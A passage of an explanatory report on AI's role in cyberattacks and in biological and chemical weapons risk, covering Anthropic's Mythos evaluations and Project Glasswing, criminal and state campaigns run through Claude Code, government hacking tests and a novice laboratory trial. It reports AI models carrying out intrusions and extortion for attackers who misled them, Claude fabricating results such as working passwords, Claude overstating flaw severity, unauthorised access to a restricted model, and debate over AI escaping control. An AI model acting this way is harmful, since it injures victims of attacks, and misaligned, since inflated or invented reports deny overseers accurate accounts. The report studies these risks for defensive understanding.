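| AISI's expert-level challenges | 5 per challenge | 73% success | No model could complete one before April 2025 |
| AISI's 32-step network attack | 10 | 3 complete attacks; 6 with the newer version | GPT-5.5: 3; Claude Opus 4.6: none |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 6 per flaw | Ran its own code in the browser engine for 21 flaws | None, with the same set-up |
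| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | 1 per flaw | 157 successes | Claude Opus 4.6: 15 |

The network test was easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The April version failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The newer version completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

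The size of the lead depends on the test. Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within weeks, succeeded 120 times on ExploitGym. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit-writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. Some early comparisons made the two models look equal because they used an older version of Mythos Preview, or tests that both models had nearly mastered.

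Evidence of a leap in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners a great deal of free computing, so they may simply have searched harder. The startup AISLE reported that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

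The sceptics' best example is curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, but the maintainers accepted only one, which was minor. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Several other AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find. That suggests AI was already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview existed.

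### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. On 7 April it named twelve launch partners, counting itself, all headquartered in the United States. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but Anthropic did not name them. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

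Members could use the model to defend their own systems and open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic asked the partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

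On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations whose code could be catastrophic if successfully attacked, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many supplied power, water, health care or communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic again declined to name them. The Financial Times reported that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

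A week later Anthropic offered members a successor, Mythos 5, and released Fable 5 to the public with the filters described earlier. An American government order then temporarily interrupted access to both models. In August Anthropic began to offer a service that uses Mythos 5 to scan customers' own code and gives them a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers cannot use the model directly or have it write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Other security companies can build products that work the same way.

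Direct access at the end of 2026 runs through a system of vetting that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out in three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply, including volunteer maintainers and independent researchers, after proving who they are. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owners' permission in order to test them. It allows exploit-writing, for up to 75 approved users.
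- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and the software that flies aircraft, with up to 25 users. The American government takes part in reviewing each application. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

Applicants must promise security measures, which for the upper two tiers include background checks. Anthropic normally keeps records of prompts and responses to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the records are normally kept for 30 days, though some customers have exemptions. The current model costs about a third of what Mythos Preview did. It is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, so vetted customers mostly get the removal of filters.

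### A private stock of other people's flaws

Anthropic also searched more than a thousand open-source projects itself, which left it with a growing list of weaknesses in software it did not own. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 37,966 candidates on 2 November, but that number is a poor measure of the danger because it includes every crash or suspicion a model produced before anyone checked it (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates of known problems, but Anthropic admits that many were real flaws it had lacked the capacity to report.

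An attacker would highly value that list. The NSA's EternalBlue exploited one secret flaw, while Anthropic knows of thousands and has a model that can write exploits for some of them. More importantly, the NSA used EternalBlue to spy, whereas Anthropic's policy is to tell the developer and normally publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. But Anthropic wrote the policy and runs the process, and its published hashes cannot prove that the list is complete.

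If Anthropic had been willing to attack, it would have had a sector advantage against anyone whose software contained flaws only it knew about. Its partners had some of the same power, since a model that checks an open-source library for a bank can also find flaws that affect everyone else who uses the library. Contracts and criminal law restrain such companies fairly well, but they restrain intelligence agencies less. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter mentioned a report that Anthropic had placed around half a dozen engineers inside the NSA, which has reasons to use some flaws rather than report them.

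Anthropic also had a more ordinary commercial advantage, because it could sell access to the model and its own scanning product, and decide which security companies could build on its technology. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, were launch partners, while many of their competitors had to wait. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the model. At the same time, OpenAI was vetting security researchers for a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, so Anthropic did not control the whole market.

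### How many flaws did anyone fix?

A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them from its own search of open-source software. Openwall's (2026) copy of the dashboard's figures shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 fixes.

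Anthropic said the numbers were low because most of the reports were recent, developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, already had too much work. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes. The proportion fixed had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The low fix rate isn't mainly due to how recent the reports are. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers had fixed only 39% of the flaws reported by that date, more than five months later. The true figure could be higher if some fixes were unannounced. The backlog may also be less serious than it looks, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without the usual independent check, and some will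 be false alarms.

The security company VulnCheck has raised doubts about the figures. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that about five months into the project, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its detailed ledger listed only 202. Claude also seemed to overstate the severity of flaws. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Claude's exact rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. But maintainers know better than contractors how people use their software, so their lower ratings probably deserve more weight.

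Companies repairing their own code did much better. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' public disclosures of flaws rose by about 120%, or 36 per firm each month, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

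The choice of Chinese firms for comparison matters because most are much smaller and disclose flaws under different rules. Compared with 26 large firms from other countries, Mosk's estimate implies a rise of only about 40%, though this comparison covers a shorter period and is less certain. The finding on repair times also covers only flaws that firms had fixed and disclosed. The extra disclosures came to roughly 470 a month across all the firms, far fewer than the 10,000 flaws in Anthropic's May update, so a large backlog of undisclosed flaws may have been building up.

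Mosk found no sign that attackers took advantage of the extra disclosures. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month started at 1.4% and fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. That drop may overstate how many attacks were prevented, because more than doubling the number of disclosed flaws would by itself cut the share by over half if attackers exploited as many as before. In Mosk's comparison with large non-Chinese firms, the number exploited did not change. The firms removed many weaknesses that attackers might have found later, but it isn't clear that they stopped many attacks in 2026.

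### Should one company choose who is defended first?

The case for restricting release is that it gives defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos Preview to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as automated testing tools did after raising similar worries. Until then, attackers could benefit more, because they can use a new flaw at once, while defenders have to write, test and install a fix. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards good enough for a general release.

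Anthropic released Fable 5 one week later, which looks inconsistent. It explains that Fable 5 blocks most risky security work altogether. That is easier than telling an attacker's request from a defender's, which Anthropic had said it could not yet do, but it leaves some legitimate users with a weaker model.

The security writer Bruce Schneier thought the danger was exaggerated. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. A reader, Chris Drake, pointed out that without those details Schneier couldn't be sure the claim about Mythos was false either. Schneier's doubt is reasonable about finding flaws, but it doesn't address the evidence on exploits, where Mythos Preview was clearly ahead.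 Anthropic says that releasing details of unrepaired flaws would endanger users, and it has published some details as repairs arrived.

The companies also had a commercial motive for restricting access. Axios observed that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals, when both companies were considering going public. That motive is a reason to want independent tests, some of which exist. But it is not evidence that the restriction was a mistake, since a company that cared only about revenue might have sold the model to everyone.

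The objection that other defenders were excluded is harder to answer. The first partners were among the organisations best able to protect themselves. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it gets no help with an old scheduling program that few others use. Independent researchers, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to companies, had to compete with Mythos Preview without having access to it. Mosk estimates that those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. The researchers whom the model displaced therefore gave the excluded companies some additional protection.

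Anthropic conceded in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It has since responded with the scanning product, $35 million in credits for open-source security and a vetting tier open to individuals. These measures address much of the complaint about small defenders, but they came months after the largest companies got the model, and credits don't give volunteers more time.

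They do nothing for firms controlled from China or Russia, which Anthropic had barred before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic argues that democracies need to keep a lead in AI, and that powerful hacking tools could strengthen their adversaries. But much of the world uses Chinese phones and routers, and flaws in those devices put their owners at risk. If Anthropic were willing to sell these firms products that scan for flaws and return only repairs, that could in principle reduce the risks without giving the firms the model.

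Nobody outside Anthropic had a formal role in choosing the first partners. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run this work. Under the October programme Anthropic still made the decisions, with the American government involved in the top tier. Published criteria are an improvement on private lobbying, but a foreign water company that Anthropic turns down can only reapply to Anthropic.

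### Access by people outside the programme

The restriction failed in a small way on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since the day it was announced. Bloomberg's source, who supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, said the group had not used the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through an outside contractor's systems, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had seen no sign of wider activity.

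The reports describe people using the model on someone else's computers, which is much less serious than stealing a copy of it. Anthropic could cut off that access once it knew, whereas the NSA had no way to recall EternalBlue. Still, the group had been using the model for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, and Anthropic engineers without security training had needed only a night with it to get a working exploit.

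## Small groups of attackers using rented AI models

In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, attackers used AI weaker than Mythos Preview. They used models that anyone could rent, sometimes through stolen accounts, or free hacking software built around such models. None of them had a monopoly on these tools, so the question is how much the AI increased the attackers' capabilities.

### One data thief and 17 organisations

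In the summer of 2025 one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running programs, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists government bodies, health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions among the targets.

The criminal set the goal, misled Claude about the purpose of the work and gave it a file of preferred methods. Claude then looked for weakly protected systems, helped break into them and decided which data to take. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much each could pay, and wrote the threatening notes. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data, which included medical records, bank details and a defence contractor's restricted documents, rather than locking victims' files as ransomware gangs do. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000,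 and a few were higher. Anthropic did not report any payments, so the criminal's profit, if any, is unknown.

Anthropic banned the criminal's Claude accounts, shared technical details with other companies and began building an automated detector for this kind of misuse. The ban could not recover the data.

OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said a sophisticated individual could now do what might otherwise have taken a team. His claim is more about labour than skill. The criminal already had methods to put in the file, so the case is weaker evidence that AI can turn a beginner into a capable hacker.

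### Thirty targets and a handful of intrusions

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group divided the work.

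People chose the targets and built the software that handed out tasks to many copies of Claude. They also decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to keep. Claude did nearly everything else, including sorting the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service and writing notes so that another operator could take over. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

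Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It based this on the volume and pace of the requests, which came faster than people could have made them. The percentage is a poor guide to how much Claude contributed to the group's success, because a thousand more failed attempts by Claude would have raised it without the group learning any more secrets.

The group got into only a handful of its targets, though these included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude also invented some results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its claims. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

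Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But there were signs that the group had already passed its access to other teams for longer operations, so banning the accounts may not have ended every intrusion.

Anthropic describes the state-backed group behind this campaign as well resourced. The campaign therefore shows a large organisation saving labour, although it is often cited as evidence that AI empowers small attackers. It is still relevant to smaller groups because the attackers relied mostly on free security tools and did little that required original research. Anthropic warned that less experienced groups could copy the approach, and later reported that they had done so within a year.

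### What attackers achieved in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hackers used its weaker models, not Mythos or Fable.

The largest thefts came from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and reached airline systems with records of tens of millions of passengers. One affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions by themselves, did nearly all of that work. But ShinyHunters had a reputation for large thefts that did not depend on AI, and nobody knows how much these affiliates would have stolen without it.

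A lone French-speaking activist is a better example of a small actor gaining power. In the spring of 2026, the activist attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from other customers, who paid for the AI. Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, targeted around 50 organisations and had Claude search day and night for new software flaws, which turned up more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. One of the students had interned at a security company, so they were not beginners.

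Other investigators describe attackers who succeeded by trying many targets. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one operator automated over 100 attacks, compromised 27 organisations and stole more than 600,000 card records. *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (Beinsure, 2026) describes a campaign that targeted more than 1,200 websites and breached over 100 companies. Some of the break-ins cost about $50.

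In November Google announced what it believed was the first attack run entirely by AI. Otto (2026) writes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the targets appeared to be French media, entertainment and education websites. The obstacle Anthropic had seen a year earlier had not lasted. However, the attack was easy to notice afterwards because the software's speed came at the expense of stealth.

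The European Commission, the European Union's executive, found signs of an attack on 22 October. The attackers reportedly used a free AI hacking platform, and the incident disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission's response may explain some of the disruption, since it took several applications offline as a precaution, according to *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026).

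A month later Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, though The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports no major disruption. In India, attackers using AI triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) summarises Microsoft's account of an intrusion at an internet provider, in which attackers accessed subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes.

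These attacks harmed people and were expensive to clean up, but investigators did not link any of them to a blackout, a death or losses anywhere near the $10 billion from NotPetya. The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 attacks in 2025 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The number in which AI reportedly did some of the attacking rose from 13 to 79. Some of the increase may reflect growing interest in the subject, because the database counts what people publish. Only 57 of its 289 entries since 2023 have two or more independent publishers.

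### Attack plans for power and water systems

An attacker who has broken into a water company's office network must still reach the industrial equipment that controls the pumps, understand it and work out which commands would do damage. In October 2026 the security company Frenos published research on whether AI could plan such attacks.

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes how Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a particular objective. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to produce a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts. Three that Frenos classed as frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%, less than the best foreign open-weight model, which reached 36.2%. The best American open-weight model reached 5.2%.

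Oddly, an open-weight model beat three frontier ones. The frontier models may have refused some requests, in which case their scores would partly reflect their safeguards. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Frenos did not name any of the models.

The study is weak evidence of how often a real attack would succeed, because the models only wrote plans. A plan that looks complete may fail because an engineer has changed a setting or can close a valve by hand. But Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and better software might have raised their scores. Industrial equipment can also react badly to unexpected commands, so an attacker with a faulty plan might still interrupt a service by accident.

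### What the security agencies warned

The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies warned that the most advanced AI would fundamentally change both attack and defence within months, not years. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), by the same agencies, advises organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, deal with old software, limit who can use critical systems and rehearse their response to a break-in. The agencies acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

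By September software makers had issued record numbers of fixes, but attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Even then, experts had not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws that companies were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC also forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, 2026, *Cyber chief*).

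Three weeks after Horne's speech, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This could mean that the predicted wave had begun, or that hackers were using AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway, in which case the total number of attacks might not have grown. To know whether AI was increasing the damage, the agency would need to compare all attacks before and after September, including those in which nobody noticed any AI.

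NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, went further. It followed a test in which AISI, the British government institute that had evaluated Mythos Preview, asked three OpenAI models to attack a simulated research company called Zero Energy. AISI and the NCSC had designed the company's network to follow many good security practices. AISI had planted a way in for the models to find in earlier simulations, but not in this one.

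According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never carried out a successful attack. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The three models came out between July and November. The median successful attack cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most large organisations' networks. AISI said the test could not show whether a model would escape detection or cause harm in a live network. The NCSC nevertheless thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks, particularly those that do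 not meet its basic standards.

### How far ordinary security goes

Some experts interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think the alarm is excessive. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called it "magical thinking" to suppose that AI would be able to hack everything and so control everything. Matt Hartman, a former American cyber security official, argued that companies can restrict what AI agents may do and watch for unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, rejected a warning by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei had not explained how the swarm would work, how it would survive or how it would escape the police.

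Much of this criticism concerns AI that escapes its developer's control, and some of it does not apply to criminals. For instance, Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, pointed out that the strongest models can run only on extremely expensive machines in data centres, so they could not copy themselves across ordinary computers. That limit doesn't prevent a criminal from renting a model, because the criminal doesn't need to own the machine it runs on.

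Good evidence supports the broader claim that familiar defences still work. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses the NCSC had seen attackers exploit were new, and that good practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The attackers' tools were also easy to detect. *Sovereign by necessity* similarly concludes that attackers in the campaigns known by August exploited outdated software, unchanged default passwords, and services that should not have been open to the internet.

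The sceptics and the agencies therefore recommend much the same measures. They differ mainly over how bad things will get, which depends on how many organisations adopt the measures in time. The falling cost of an attack matters more here than how capable the AI is. In March 2026 the NCSC reported that a full attempt at a simulated company attack cost about £65, but no public model could finish it. By December a typical success against a better-defended network cost $168. An attacker who spent that much on each of 100 real companies and got into only one would have spent $16,800, less than a quarter of the smallest ransom in the 2025 extortion case. Laundering the money and replacing banned accounts would add to the cost, and many victims would refuse to pay, but at these prices it can still be worth attacking small firms that hackers once ignored.

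Johnson (2026) reports in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that the security company XBOW found mid-priced and open-weight models doing work that similar models had failed at six months earlier. An attacker can run one of these cheaper models many times for the price of a single attempt with the best model, and sometimes get better results overall.

The French-speaking activist broke into at least four websites through a flaw that nobody had documented, so the NCSC's finding that attackers exploited nothing new does not hold for every case. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, though that figure covers all attackers, with or without AI. Installing updates promptly cannot stop attacks on zero-days, but organisations can still use other ordinary measures, such as separating their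 networks and watching for intruders, to limit what attackers reach after they get in.

Some of the advice is also difficult to follow for the organisations that need it most. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix internet-facing systems within hours. A bank with a large security team may manage that, but a small waterworks may have nobody on duty who can do it, and testing an update could interrupt the water supply. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. If an attacker's AI makes a mistake, the attacker can move on to another target, but a defender's AI can cause an outage by shutting down the wrong machine.

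### Faster attacks on more targets

These attackers, except perhaps those who found new flaws, did not hold a sector advantage. Well-run organisations could resist them, and rival criminals could rent the same models. Owners of old, neglected servers may have been helpless, but they had been vulnerable to competent hackers for years. The attackers gained speed and the ability to pursue many more targets at once. This fits the NCSC's forecast in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make hostile actors quicker and more efficient without changing their goals much.

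Rented AI models still give small groups of attackers substantial uplift. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous users no longer stood out by their technical skill, but by how well they organised AI agents to work together. One person can now carry out data theft that used to take a team. The evidence on sabotage of power or water supplies consists of written plans, simulations and a few break-ins that caused no major disruption.

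An attacker who rents a model depends on the company that runs it, which can notice the misuse and close the account. Anthropic did so in both of the 2025 campaigns, but only after the attackers had taken data. Stolen access keys make misuse harder to notice because the attacker's requests appear to come from an honest customer. One Russian-speaking criminal used such keys while attacking about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed, but success might have given one criminal a stronger tool than most defenders had, at least until Anthropic noticed.

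Anthropic has no such control over models that attackers download. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the December test results during 2027. Attackers will then be able to run models that strong on their own hardware, where no developer can monitor them or cut them off.

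## What AI adds to the danger of biological and chemical weapons

An AI model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself because the target is another computer. But someone has to physically make a biological or chemical weapon, keep it stable and get it to its victims. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own chemical plant, yet its rush-hour nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people, far fewer than it might have. Investigators have linked no deaths to the cult's attempts at biological weapons.

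Unlike a chemical, which harms only the people it reaches, a contagious disease can spread around the world, so it could give even a small group what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage. The risk depends largely on how much AI would help such a group with the physical work.

### Design tools and laboratory advisers

Two kinds of AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The first is design tools, which are narrow AI systems trained on molecules, proteins or genomes to propose new ones with properties the user asks for. For example, one might propose a protein that should stick to a virus and block it. Design tools mostly help experts, because the user gets a string of letters and still has to judge whether the proposal is worth making, make it and test it.

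General-purpose models can explain a procedure, suggest why an experiment failed or interpret a photograph of a dish of cells. In principle this advice helps novices most, because experts already know much of it. But a lot of laboratory skill is tacit. People learn it by watching and practising, and text may not convey it well.

General-purpose AI models and specialized design tools are starting to merge. On a protein-design test, Anthropic reports a score of 85.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. A general-purpose model that can run software may also operate a design tool for someone who couldn't use it alone, though that person would still have to do the laboratory work.

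No single actor has exclusive access to AI design tools, because academics publish many of them for anyone to download. In a 2025 survey of roughly 370 biological AI models, Epoch AI found that only about 3% had any safeguards.

### Toxic molecules that nobody made

In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment they had run for a Swiss conference on new technologies and weapons. Their drug-design software normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. They made it favor toxic molecules instead, and in less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 that met their threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents that were not in its training data, as well as new molecules it predicted would be more toxic than the known agents.

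The rediscovered agents suggest that the predictions had some value. But the researchers made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the new ones would be as poisonous as predicted. The experiment also didn't show that anyone could manufacture, store or effectively spread them.

Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack used sarin, which chemists had known since the 1930s, so a shortage of toxic molecules was not what held the group back. A new molecule could help a state whose chemists can already make such agents, because it might not appear on regulators' lists. For a small group without that skill, 40,000 more candidate molecules would change very little.

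### Sixteen working viruses from 302 designs

A team at the Arc Institute and Stanford University went further in September 2025 by making bacteriophages that its AI had designed. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The team used the Evo models, which learn from DNA roughly as a chatbot's model learns from text, to generate complete genomes for relatives of a well-studied bacteriophage.

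The researchers chose 302 designs to build, and 16 of them, about 5%, produced working viruses. Some grew faster than the natural virus when the two competed, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to it. Doctors might eventually use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

These designs are much stronger evidence of a new capability than the toxic molecules, because they worked outside the computer. They are weak evidence of danger from amateurs. The genome has only about 5,400 letters, and the team started from a natural template and had the skill to build hundreds of candidates and discard the failures. Testing was also easy, since a working virus visibly kills the bacteria in a dish. No equally quick test shows whether a new virus would spread between people. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and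 plants from its training data.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models.

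The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three represented the core work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

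Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and so few people succeeded that only a very large difference would have been. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from greatly reducing the success rate to more than doubling it.

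The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. They calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with completion rates this low would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The study showed some signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% with AI and 62.5% without), but this was one of several comparisons, and people who stay in a study may differ from those who leave. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers divided every task except measuring liquids into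 smaller steps, 22 in all, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still, it suggests that a gain as large as fivefold is very unlikely for these AI models and users.

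AI helped so little partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and novices could not easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a dish or what healthy cells look like. Some participants may also have used the models badly. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. However, those who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

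The conditions were easier than a real attacker's in some ways, because participants had a working laboratory and did not need to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. The conditions were harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home, ask a biologist or continue after eight weeks. A patient group with one trained member might do much better, with or without AI.

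The trial also tested models that are now old. Participants had access to models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Newer models may well help more, but finding out would require another trial. Higher scores on written biology tests do not show that a novice would succeed in the laboratory, since the 2025 models already beat experts on such tests.

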